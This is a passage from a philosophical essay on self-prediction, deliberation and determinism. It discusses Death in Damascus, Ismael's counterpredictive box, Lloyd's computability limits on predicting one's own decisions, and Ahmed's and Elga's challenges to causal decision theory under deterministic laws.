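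An ignorance theorist could say that the woman's belief falls short of certainty, which is plausible for most real people. The theorist could also say that she is only completing a decision she has in effect made, but this is less plausible because Hieronymi stipulates that her belief comes from testimony and that she has not yet settled the question for herself. The example is special in that the reasons favor the predicted choice, so believing that she will adopt gives her no reason against adopting.

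### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published an example in 1978 in which a prediction gives the agent a reason against the predicted act. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death has already chosen where to wait, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. Suppose she values survival at 100 and the journey at −10.

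| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| She goes to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Because the predictor is perfect, p is also her credence that Death is waiting there. Her choice now has no effect on where Death is, so causal decision theory uses this same credence to evaluate both options:

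- Going: (1 − p) × 90 + p × (−10) = 90 − 100p.
- Staying: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 100 = 100p.

If she is sure she will stay, p is 0, and going is better by 90 to 0. If she is sure she will go, p is 1, and staying is better by 100 to −10. So being sure of either choice makes the other look better. The two choices are equally good only when 90 − 100p = 100p, which gives p = 0.45 and a value of 45 for each.

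In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence about which act she will choose doesn't affect the difference in value between her options. Here the difference between going and staying is 90 − 200p, where p is her credence that she will go, and it changes sign at p = 0.45. Philosophers call this feature *decision dependence*, and Fusco (2023) credits it to Gibbard and Harper and to Brian Skyrms. Evidential decision theory avoids this dependence because it supposes each act indicatively, so Death is in Aleppo if she goes and in Damascus if she stays. Going is then worth −10 and staying 0, so she should stay.

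### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Skyrms's response, in a book of 1990, was his model of deliberation as a gradual revision of act credences. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives one version of the rule. At each step, the agent works out the average value of her options, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to take each. She then multiplies her credence in each option by its value divided by that average. If the traveller starts with a credence of 0.2 that she will go, the average is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30, and her new credence is 0.2 × 70/30, or about 0.467. The steps continue like this:

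| Step | Credence that she will go | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

At 0.45 neither option is better than average, so her credences stop changing, a state called *deliberational equilibrium*. She has to adjust gradually to reach it. If she became certain at every step that she would do whatever then looked better, she would switch between 0 and 1 forever. The rule also never changes the credences of someone who begins with certainty, because multiplying a credence of 0 leaves it at 0.

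Frank Arntzenius approached the problem in 2008 through regret. Joyce formulates two principles that he says Arntzenius links to regret. The strong one forbids any choice that the agent knows she will regret as soon as she has made it. The traveller would regret either choice, so it forbids both. The weak one forbids such a choice only if the agent has an alternative that she would not regret, so it forbids neither of the traveller's choices. Arntzenius connects these principles with a rule about how an agent's desires at different times should be related. If her desires will change only because she learns something, how much she wants an option now should equal her present expectation of how much she will want it later. To apply the rule to her own choice, she has to treat having made it as something she learns.

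Tossing a coin may not help her. If the coin sends her to Aleppo and she knows that Death foresaw the result, she will want to stay. Joyce points out that agents can often ignore the result of a randomising device, and that someone could penalise them for using one.

Joyce responds by distinguishing evaluating an option from being ready to act on the evaluation. At p = 0.2, causal decision theory does rate going above staying, but Joyce argues that an agent should act on such a rating only if it meets two conditions. It must reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause, which here includes evidence about what she is likely to do. It must also be consistent with her being confident that she will choose the option it rates highest. The rating at 0.2 fails the first condition because noticing that she prefers to go gives her evidence that she will go, which she has not yet taken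 into account. It fails the second because going looks best only while she thinks she is unlikely to go. At equilibrium both conditions hold, the second trivially, since either act would be a best act. Joyce concludes that the agent may rationally do either.

This conclusion complicates Joyce's position on act credences. In 2002, he said that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in making an action rational, but in the 2009 slides he allows that they can matter when they bear on what the acts would cause. A causal decision theorist who follows Levi in doing without act credences can't calculate the value of either city for the traveller, because both values depend on p.

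While the traveller deliberates, the figure of 0.45 is a prediction. At equilibrium, Joyce says, it becomes a measure of how strongly she is motivated to go, and is no longer simply a prediction. She can still use it to judge where Death is waiting, he argues, because if her motives alone determine what she does, she should expect to act as if she were choosing at random with those probabilities. But if she picks Aleppo and can turn back on the road, she will be nearly sure that Death is ahead of her, and she will no longer be in equilibrium.

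When the evidence is less than perfect, the equilibrium can also depend on what the agent assumes about her freedom. Joyce's main example is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion. You can shoot a king, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, or refrain, which is worth 0. In your population, 30 per cent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Shooting is worth 4 at first, but learning that you will shoot raises your credence in the lesion from 0.3 to 0.75, which makes shooting worth −5. Equilibrium requires a credence of 0.5 in the lesion, and Joyce finds two ways of getting there:

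- You keep fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, and end with a credence of 0.6 that you will shoot. Joyce thinks this suits someone who sees her choice as unrestricted by the lesion.
- You keep fixed how likely each act is with and without the lesion, and end with a credence of 0.4. This suits a compatibilist who sees her choice as partly an effect of the lesion.

Joyce leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. The traveller doesn't have to choose between them, because with a perfect predictor each act goes with exactly one city, and either can be inferred with certainty from the other.

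### What a prediction of oneself is evidence for

The traveller's prediction "I shall go to Aleppo" can make itself true in the way Velleman describes, if believing it gives her a further motive to go. It can also make itself false, if she infers from it that Death is in Aleppo and therefore stays. The outcome depends on how she uses the belief. She stops deliberating if she treats it as a decision, but if she treats it as evidence about where Death is, she reasons from it and may then have to withdraw it. The woman considering adoption can keep her prediction throughout because nothing she infers from it counts against adopting.

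People need not ignore what they can predict about themselves. Hieronymi gives the example of a player who expects to lose a match and therefore decides to throw it to save her strength. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of how they are likely to go wrong. He defends this against the charge that it evades responsibility, but also sets limits to it. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, predicts that he will never write a book review that he has good reason to write. When an editor offers him the review, his record is a good reason to decline, because he would probably not write it if he accepted. Once he has accepted and is at his desk, however, his record is no reason not to write. If he treats it as one, he will bring about the failure he predicted.

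## Why an agent inside the world cannot always predict itself

Professor Procrastinate predicts his own behaviour from his record, and he is usually right. Many philosophers have assumed that in a deterministic world a predictor who knew enough would always be right. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, Suppes (1993) observes that discussions of determinism seldom distinguish "deterministic" from "predictable", and he quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that if determinism holds, anyone who knew enough about the past could predict the future. The idea goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from its knowledge of every force in nature and the position of every particle.

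Laplace did not place this intellect anywhere in the world. A predictor that is part of the world, as Emmy is, can fail because of logic, computation or size. Logic is the limit when the event depends on the prediction in a way that makes every prediction wrong. Computation is the limit when the calculation takes longer than the time available, and size is the limit when the predictor's memory cannot hold the facts it needs. An agent may face any one of these limits without the others.

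### A device that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Write 0 for green, 1 for red and p for the prediction. The box's response is then

f(p) = 1 − p.

The prediction is right only if f(p) = p. Such a p is called a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after the system has received it and responded. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so neither prediction is a fixed point. The equation p = 1 − p has the solution ½, but the box can only show green or red. If the answer could be random, ½ would make sense as a probability. The traveller in Damascus has a similar problem with any firm prediction of her own choice, although hers comes from what she wants.

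The box needs no free will or randomness, and it works in a fully deterministic world. Anyone who can build a circuit with two inputs and two outputs can build it. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) sets out the conditions for the puzzle. The predictor must produce its prediction in physical form at a fixed time before the event, and the other system must receive the prediction and then do the opposite. Under these conditions, the predictor fails even with perfect information and unlimited computing power.

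The predictor may still know what will happen. Suppose it enters 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the red light will flash. It still cannot enter 1, because then the green light would flash. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor may even have the right answer stored in its memory, as long as it doesn't reveal it. So the box limits which predictions can be correct once revealed to it, but an observer may still know the outcome privately.

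It is harder to hide a prediction from an agent when the agent makes the prediction itself. Few agents always do the opposite of what they predict they will do. But if an agent did, and its prediction always affected its choice, it could never predict that choice correctly.

### From Popper to the book of life

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor could completely predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. Two concern the difficulty of storing a full description of oneself. The third uses Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. Popper suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the computer to return an error message whenever it meets such a question,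 and that the computer could easily predict this message.

In works beginning in 1960, Donald MacKay considered a person who learns of a prediction about herself. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes MacKay's 1967 version, in which the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and a computer can predict a person's choice from the state of her brain. If she reads the prediction, her brain changes, because learning something is a physical change. The computer's description of her is then out of date. It can calculate again from the new state, but if she reads the new prediction, her brain changes again.

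MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he held that a prediction is true only if it would hold regardless of whether she learned of it or believed it. They find this implausible, because it requires a future act not to depend on earlier events that help to cause it. If an observer keeps the prediction from her and she does what it says, it is natural to say that he was right. The series of new calculations may also end at once, because reading a prediction changes her brain but need not change her choice. In the case of the woman who believed her friend's prediction that she would adopt a child, a second calculation that allowed for her belief would give the same answer.

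In 1965 Michael Scriven described an agent that can defy a prediction without being told what it is. The agent has the same information and calculating power as the predictor, so it can work out the prediction for itself and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the next year that this depends on how fast the agent and the predictor each calculate. Rummens and Cuypers describe the race this reply suggests, in which the predictor makes a secret second prediction, the agent responds to that, the predictor makes a third, and so on. They end the race by fixing when the predictor must answer, early enough for the system being predicted to react.

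Scriven also inferred that the predictor's information must be false or incomplete. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused what the information implies with what the predictor can deduce from it. A full description of the world before noon, together with deterministic laws, implies which light will flash at noon. But the predictor's act of deducing and announcing an answer is also an event in that world and affects the light.

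Alvin Goldman's "book of life" (1968) is the opposite case. The book correctly records a man's whole life, including the days when he reads it. Goldman argued that in some possible deterministic worlds, the man could read it without making any of it false. Suppose it says that he will put the book down at noon and make tea. He reads the sentence, wants some tea, and makes it. The prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after he reads it, and he doesn't have to act against his will to fulfil it.

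For a choice between two acts, there are only four ways in which an agent's act can depend on the prediction it sees:

| Agent's response | Act if shown 0 | Act if shown 1 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 0 regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does what it is shown | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | Neither |

Rummens and Cuypers call Goldman's book "a quirky exception" and say that equations of the form p = f(p) generally have no solution. That seems too strong for a single choice between two acts, since three of the four responses have one. The table doesn't show how often real people respond in each way. A whole book is harder to write than one prediction, because every sentence has to remain true after the man reads it. If he would do the opposite of whatever a single page predicted, no version of that page could be correct.

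### What the box shows about determinism

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism implies predictability only for an observer outside the universe. They argue that the initial state of the universe fixes both p, the prediction that someone inside it makes, and a, the act that follows. An outside observer makes a further prediction, p*, which is not an event in the universe and so can take the value of a. A predictor inside the universe is right only if p equals a, and the initial state has already settled whether it does. Prediction from inside usually works because the predictor has little effect on its subject. For example, an astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit can ignore the effect of the calculation on the planet.

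Victor Gijsbers disagrees about the importance of being outside the universe. As Takács reports his argument, an outside observer also uses some method to make its predictions. If the method is an algorithm, a machine inside the universe can run the same algorithm on itself and do the opposite of the result, without anyone telling it the prediction. Gijsbers traces the puzzle to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

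A theorem in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives a similar construction for any deterministic predictor that always answers within a stated number of steps. The construction is an experiment that includes a copy of the predictor and runs it on a description of the experiment itself. The predictor's answer, P, then sets a switch so that the outcome is 1 − P. The predictor is therefore wrong about this experiment, although it may be right about many others.

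In his reply to Gijsbers, Rummens accepts that the example works but denies that every such case comes from Turing's result. The box with two lights involves no undecidable question, since anyone who knows which prediction went in can say which light will flash. Rummens also points out that Gijsbers's machine cannot respond if the outside observer changes its method, because the two never interact. He concedes that the idea of an outside observer is not very clear and may have to be dropped.

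*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that for any device that infers facts about the universe, there is some function it cannot infer. The result holds even if the universe has finitely many states, or if the device can do more than any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), which supports the view that the limit is more general than Turing's. But a second device may be able to infer the function that the first cannot, so the result doesn't show that there is an event no method can predict. Takács goes further and concludes from Gijsbers's argument that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but this does not follow.

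Ismael asks why a predictor inside the world could not at least have all the information that Laplace's intellect had. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, guarantees a later one, because something not on the list might interfere. The list guarantees the later event only if nothing else exists, and no one inside the world can establish that by collecting more events. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here tomorrow may depend on events whose influence has not yet arrived.

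She infers that deterministic laws imply less than people suppose: the state of the whole universe at one time may fix everything later, but the events in an agent's own causal past do not fix what it will do even a moment later. If she is right, neither I nor anyone near me has access, before I choose, to the information that would settle my choice.

This explains why nobody inside the world could predict everything, but it doesn't fully explain why the predictor fails with the box. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* raises a difficulty for explanations that appeal to measurement error. An engineer can make a box so tolerant that small errors don't matter, and then a predictor can know enough about it and still fail. Ismael covers this case by adding that every route from the predictor's information to the light passes through the prediction. Even a predictor that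 knows all it needs about the box fails, because it supplies the box's input.

In an earlier book, *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Ismael drew a conclusion about the laws of nature, which Dorst defends. On the *Humean* view, the laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, including future events, and do not make events happen. The laws would then depend partly on what the box is going to do, so a predictor with such a box in its future could not yet know them. That is a large conclusion to draw from a box with two lights and a switch. The predictor that knows the answer but cannot enter it suggests a simpler explanation, because it fails despite knowing everything relevant.

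Other critics think there is nothing to explain. Dorst cites Garrett and Joaquin, who argued in 2021 that it is contradictory to suppose that an unfailing predictor reveals its prediction to a working box of this kind. Dorst agrees that this is contradictory but still wants to know why, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only establishes it.

Popper and Takács both take the puzzle to refute "scientific determinism", which Takács defines as the thesis that every event can in principle be calculated in advance. The box does refute that thesis if the calculation must take place inside the world and its result must reach the box. But it doesn't count against determinism in the sense relevant to the example of the judge who keeps his hand down.

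### How much computation self-prediction takes

Even an agent that is not contrary and has all the facts about itself still has to calculate its choice from them. Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses results from computer science to argue that this is hard in general. He assumes that the laws of physics govern the agent's decision making and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He also considers only yes-or-no decisions. Such an agent, which he calls a *decider*, is then equivalent to a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers.

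Lloyd first shows that no general method can predict what every decider will do. The proof is a variant of Turing's, and one way to give it is as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the descriptions of any decider and any problem, and always correctly returns "yes", "no" or "never answers".
2. Use H to build a new decider, C. When C receives the description of a decider, it asks H what that decider would answer if given its own description as the problem.
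3. If H returns "yes", C answers no. If H returns anything else, C answers yes.
4. Give C its own description. If H returns "yes", C answers no. If H returns "no" or "never answers", C answers yes.
5. H is wrong in every case, so there is no such program.

This proof allows the decider unlimited time and memory, which no real agent has. Lloyd therefore adds a time limit, T, which grows with the length of the descriptions. If a decider hasn't answered after T steps, that counts as a no. One can then predict any decider's answer by running it for T steps, but Lloyd shows that no general method of prediction can always finish within T steps.

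To see why, number the deciders and let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k within the limit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define g(k) = 1 − f(k, k). If a program could always calculate f within the limit, a program could also calculate g within it, ignoring the small cost of reversing the answer. That program would be one of the deciders and would have a number of its own. Give it that number as its problem, and its answer must satisfy

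g(g) = 1 − f(g, g) = 1 − g(g).

As with the box, neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. So a general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly concludes that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own actions.

Lloyd then applies the argument to deciders that can answer questions about themselves. Such a decider cannot answer every question about its own future decisions, whether or not its time is limited. A decider that simulates itself step by step takes at least as long as it would take to decide, and Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient "to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". For example, a chess program that needs ten seconds for its search cannot predict its move in five seconds by running the same search on the same computer.

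Lloyd takes this to explain why people believe they have free will. He says that, in general, they cannot know what they will decide without going through a process at least as long as the decision itself. The theorems concern methods that have to work for every decider, so a particular decider may still be easy to predict. Lloyd's examples include a thermostat and himself. He used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

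She did not have to simulate her husband's brain, and there can be shortcuts for predicting programs too. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions, discards the results and takes a queen whenever it can. Anyone who reads the last lines of its code can predict the capture without running the search, and so could the program if it had access to its code. Lloyd adds that no general method can identify in advance which decisions are predictable, but people can still recognise many easy cases.

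The extra time needed to predict someone else can also be small. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice can predict Bob if she has only a little more computing power than he has, so the limit does not make Bob unpredictable to everyone.

Ismael disagrees with Lloyd about why people think of themselves as free. She thinks it is because they can override any prediction they learn of, and that the speed of the calculation is irrelevant. Even an agent with a quick way to calculate its decision could treat the result as new information and do something else. But her point applies only if the agent would in fact respond by changing its mind. An agent with a quick method and no wish to defy the result would know what it was going to do.

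Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, also doubt that speed matters to freedom. They imagine a cook named John who remembers his late wife one morning and makes a Canadian omelette. Overnight, scientists have scanned his flat and started a simulation inside a safe. It correctly predicts the omelette, but it may finish before or after breakfast. They argue that this timing can't affect whether John chose freely. They think his freedom depends on whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If it did, the simulation was in a sense another copy of John, and he was still the source of the choice. They conjecture that most successful predictions of complex processes have to contain such a copy, but they haven't been able to prove it.

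### Storing a description of oneself

A predictor also needs somewhere to store its information. Imagine a world of ten switches, each on or off, four of which make up the predictor. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the predictor has only 2⁴ = 16, so it cannot have a different record for each state of the world. It can't even have a different record for each of the 64 states of the other six switches. In general, a part with fewer possible states than the whole cannot tell all the states of the whole apart.

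Some large worlds are still simple enough to describe in a small space. If the ten switches were always all on or all off, a single switch could record their state. Computer scientists measure this kind of simplicity by *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols and then stops. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses algorithmic complexity to measure the capability of an embedded agent, which it models as a computation that the environment also carries out. A small agent could store a short program that generates a very regular world, but it could not store an exact account of every world it might be in.

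It may seem that an agent can't store a complete description of itself either. If a program contained a full copy of its own text plus anything else, it would be longer than itself. A program can nevertheless obtain its own text, because it can store one part and construct the rest. The same trick works in English:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

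Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words are used twice, once copied as they are and once put in quotation marks, so the instruction never has to contain a complete copy of itself. A program can reproduce its own code in the same way and then process the result in any way, for example by counting the letters or searching for errors.

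The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this, known as the *recursion theorem*. Take any computable procedure g that accepts the text of a program and an input. There is then a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = g(e, x).

So e behaves exactly as if it had received its own text along with the input. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes such programs as ones "whose behavior can depend on (an encoding of) their own description". The experiment that outputs 1 − P relies on this theorem because it has to pass a description of itself to the predictor.

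A program's text can stay short and fixed while its memory fills with intermediate results. A program with a copy of its own text has no complete record of its state as it runs, but to predict its output it needs only the text, the input and enough time to reason about them.

The agent also needs a method of prediction that finishes. Suppose a program's first step is to simulate itself from start to finish and wait for the result. The simulated program begins with the same step, and so does the program inside that, so none of them ever finishes. The program can avoid this by examining its code without running all of it. For example, it might find that the last line always returns the same move, or use the code to prove something else about its output.

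### What this gives someone who is deciding

Some accounts of deliberation require a kind of ignorance. Kapitan's deliberator presumes that her beliefs don't imply what she will do, and Pereboom's is not certain what she will do. The limits on self-prediction help deliberators meet such conditions, but only in some cases. A contrary agent cannot form a correct and stable prediction of its choice, and an agent facing a hard problem may have no quicker way to learn its answer than to work through the problem.

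These limits don't help with the banknote problem. The agent's program is short, and by Kleene's theorem it can have access to its own full text. The calculation is brief because it only compares two numbers. The agent also has no tendency to do the opposite of what it predicts, so if it concludes that it will take the ten, it can take the ten and be right. None of the limits prevents it from knowing its choice in advance, unless it tries to find out by running a complete copy of itself first.

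An agent's ignorance of what it will do would not give it alternatives in the sense that the consequence argument concerns. The laws and the past, including the prediction fed into the box, had already fixed which light the box would flash. Lloyd accepts that his results are neutral on this point. A compatibilist can take them to justify the feeling that a decision is open, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain why we have that feeling even though it is an illusion. Stephen Wolfram had traced the apparent freedom of the will to the lack of shortcuts in predicting the brain, and Krumm and Müller quote Selmer Bringsjord's similar objection to him, that a will may seem free without being free.

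Rummens and Cuypers argue that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. The box defeats every prediction it receives, and nobody thinks it is free. If someone predicts that I will help my neighbour mend his shed tomorrow, and I see no good reason not to, I can help him freely and the prediction will be right. They think a related ability, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control", may matter more. A person with this control may go along with a prediction, or may decide to do something else if she learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. Her decision depends on her reasons, and the process may be fully deterministic.

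She can have this ability even if she knows what she will choose, and the agent with the banknotes would have it too. If that agent learned that the ten-dollar bill was counterfeit, it would revise its prediction and take the five. As things are, it has no reason to take the five, and it may know that it will take the ten.

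## What to hold fixed when supposing a different choice under determinism

An agent that knows it will take the ten-dollar bill still has to suppose that it takes the five if it wants to compare the two options. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together entail that it takes the ten, as in the consequence argument. If it had taken the five, either the past or the laws would have been different, so the agent needs a way to decide which to change when it imagines taking the five.

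Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) explains why determinism is awkward for causal decision theory. The theory tells an agent to hold fixed whatever she has no causal control over, which includes the distant past and the laws. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail what she will do, which she does control. She therefore can't hold fixed everything outside her control and still suppose that she chooses differently.

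### A broken law or a different past

On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A happens. If our world is deterministic and A did not happen, no world in which A happens can match our entire past and keep all our laws, so judging closeness requires a trade-off between the two. David Lewis set out the best-known version of this trade-off in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979).

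*Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of an article that Arif Ahmed published in 2014, illustrates Lewis's view with Richard Nixon's washing machine. Nixon does not press the button. If he had, a neuron might have fired just beforehand in a small violation of our laws of nature, a "miracle" like the one Lewis imagined in the judge's case. Everything after that would have followed our laws, and his clothes would have been ready an hour later. Causal decision theorists like this account because the past is the same whether or not he presses the button, so only later events depend on what he does. In Newcomb's problem, it implies that the opaque box would have had the same contents whichever option the agent had taken.

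Cian Dorr's "Against Counterfactual Miracles" (2016) instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On this view, if Nixon had pressed the button, our laws would still have held without exception, and the past would have been slightly different. It would have differed at every earlier time, back to the beginning of the universe, because two worlds with the same deterministic laws that match exactly at one time match at all times. But the differences might involve only the exact arrangement of some atoms. Drescher's claim to have a choice about whether the universe had property Q a billion years ago fits this view.

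Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe how Dorr defends holding the laws fixed and letting the distant past differ. It sounds wrong to say that Newtonian physics would have been false if I had dropped this cup. It seems less absurd that atoms would have been in different places in the distant past, because hardly anyone tries to find out where each one was, while people spend their lives trying to discover the laws. Williamson and Sandgren still think it is a drawback to say that the universe would have started differently if I had dropped a cup.

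### Replacing the mechanism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models offers a method that mentions neither miracles nor the distant past. A model is a list of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others. Let U be the background conditions, A the agent's act and C the result:

A = f(U), C = g(A, U).

To *intervene* and set A to some value a, we replace the equation A = f(U) with A = a, leave U and g unchanged, and then calculate C. McCarthy and Hayes did much the same when they cut an automaton's output line and fed in a signal from outside.

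The method assumes that we can replace the mechanism behind the act without disturbing anything else in the model. This is roughly what happens in a randomised drug trial, where a coin toss replaces the doctor's usual way of choosing who gets the drug. When someone deliberates, nothing replaces f, because f is her deliberation, but the model represents her choice as coming from outside, like Alexei's button presses. This is harmless in a small model of a woman, an umbrella and the weather, where nothing else depends on how she decides. But if the model also contains a predictor that runs f, the intervention changes her act but not the prediction. And if the model describes a whole deterministic universe, deleting f means breaking a law at the moment of the act, so the result is close to Lewis's.

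### A bet on the past

It hardly matters in ordinary decisions whether the agent imagines a misfiring neuron or a few displaced atoms, but Ahmed constructs decisions in which it does in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In his draft's version, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 or lowers it to take Bet 2, and she must do one or the other.

*P: the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.*

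| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She also thinks she is free, at least in the sense that a theory of rational choice should apply to her decisions.

P is about what the world was like long ago, and she can't affect that. On Lewis's account, P would have the same truth value whichever hand movement she made, because the miracle comes only shortly before the movement. So she uses the same credence, q, for both bets:

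- Bet 1: q × 10 − (1 − q) × 1 = 11q − 1.
- Bet 2: q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10 = 11q − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever q is, so causal decision theory recommends it. Pearl's method gives the same result, because intervening on her hand does not change the ancient past.

But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Nobody in her position ever wins or loses $10. A bookmaker who repeated the offer could take unlimited money from someone who always chose Bet 1.

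Suzie could win $10 only if the past determined that she would take Bet 2 and she took Bet 1 anyway, which would break a law of nature. Ahmed therefore also describes Bet 1 as a bet that pays $10 if someone breaks a law of nature in the next few minutes and loses $1 if nobody does. Bet 2 pays $1 if the laws hold, and Suzie is certain that they will.

Ahmed gives two reasons why Suzie's case is harder for a causal decision theorist to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes also tend to leave with less money. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor never made mistakes, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory must recommend it too. Second, plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, while it would take a strange person to believe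 in an infallible predictor. His survey was informal, and causal decision theorists could still defend Bet 1. But they would then have to explain why anyone should choose it for the sake of an advantage that depends on a law of nature being broken.

### A bet on the laws

Dorr's account avoids this result. If Suzie had raised her hand, the past would have been different in whatever way the laws required, so P would have been false and she would have lost $1. The account also handles Ahmed's companion case, where Lewis's view that a law would have been false causes a bigger problem.

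A scientist has strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L. She can endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her. Being wrong is worth 0. If she is 99 per cent confident in L, it seems obvious that she should endorse it. On Lewis's account, however, these are the results of her two options, leaving aside some unusual ways in which L might be false:

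| How things actually are | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | Right | Right |
| L is true and she denies it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

In the first row, L and the past determine that she endorses L, so she would have denied it only if some event had violated L. L would then have been false and her denial correct. In the second row, L and the past determine that she denies L, so endorsing it would also have required a violation of L, and she would have been wrong. Endorsing and denying L therefore do equally well if L is true, and denying it does better if L is false, so her 99 per cent confidence in L never counts in favour of endorsing it. Causal decision theory permits her to deny L however strong her evidence for it is, and recommends denying it if she has any doubt.

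Dorr's account holds the laws fixed, so it lets her endorse L. But Williamson and Sandgren point out that it has a similar problem with the past. Suppose the scientist is certain of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in an exact state, H. On Dorr's account, if she had denied H, the past would have been different, so H would have been false and her denial correct. Causal decision theory therefore again permits her to bet against what she believes. Kment adds a counterpart to Suzie's bets, in which the proposition combines the *actual* past with whatever laws hold in the imagined world. Combined with Dorr's counterfactuals, causal decision theory recommends the bet that is certain to lose. These propositions are stranger than Ahmed's, but a rule for choosing should work for odd bets too.

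### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the difficulty extends beyond these two accounts. He considers every theory that fits Joyce's general formula, which evaluates an option by weighting each outcome by its probability on the supposition that the agent takes that option.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 would lead, under D, to her raising her hand now. She faces one of two problems:

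- *Betting on the laws.* Raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She wants only to be right.
- *Newcomb on the past.* She gets a large benefit, M, if H is true, and a small benefit, T, if she keeps her hand down.

The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's, with H in the role of the million dollars. She can't affect H, and keeping her hand down gets her T either way, so a causal decision theorist wants to say that she should keep it down. In the first problem it seems that she should raise it. Elga proves that no theory of this kind can say both. In a slightly simplified form, the proof is:

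1. Let a be the probability of D on the supposition that she raises her hand, and d the probability of H on the supposition that she keeps it down.
2. If she keeps her hand down, H and D can't both be true, so on that supposition D is false with a probability of at least d. Endorsing D is better in the first problem only if a is greater than this probability. So a is greater than d.
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true, so on that supposition H has a probability of at least a. For keeping her hand down to be better in the second problem however large M is compared with T, raising it must not make H more probable. So a is not greater than d.
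4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

Elga doesn't say which claim to give up, and he says he wishes he did not have to choose. He mentions the possibility of holding the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. But that leaves open what to hold fixed in a decision that combines the two problems, and he sees no obvious general rule.

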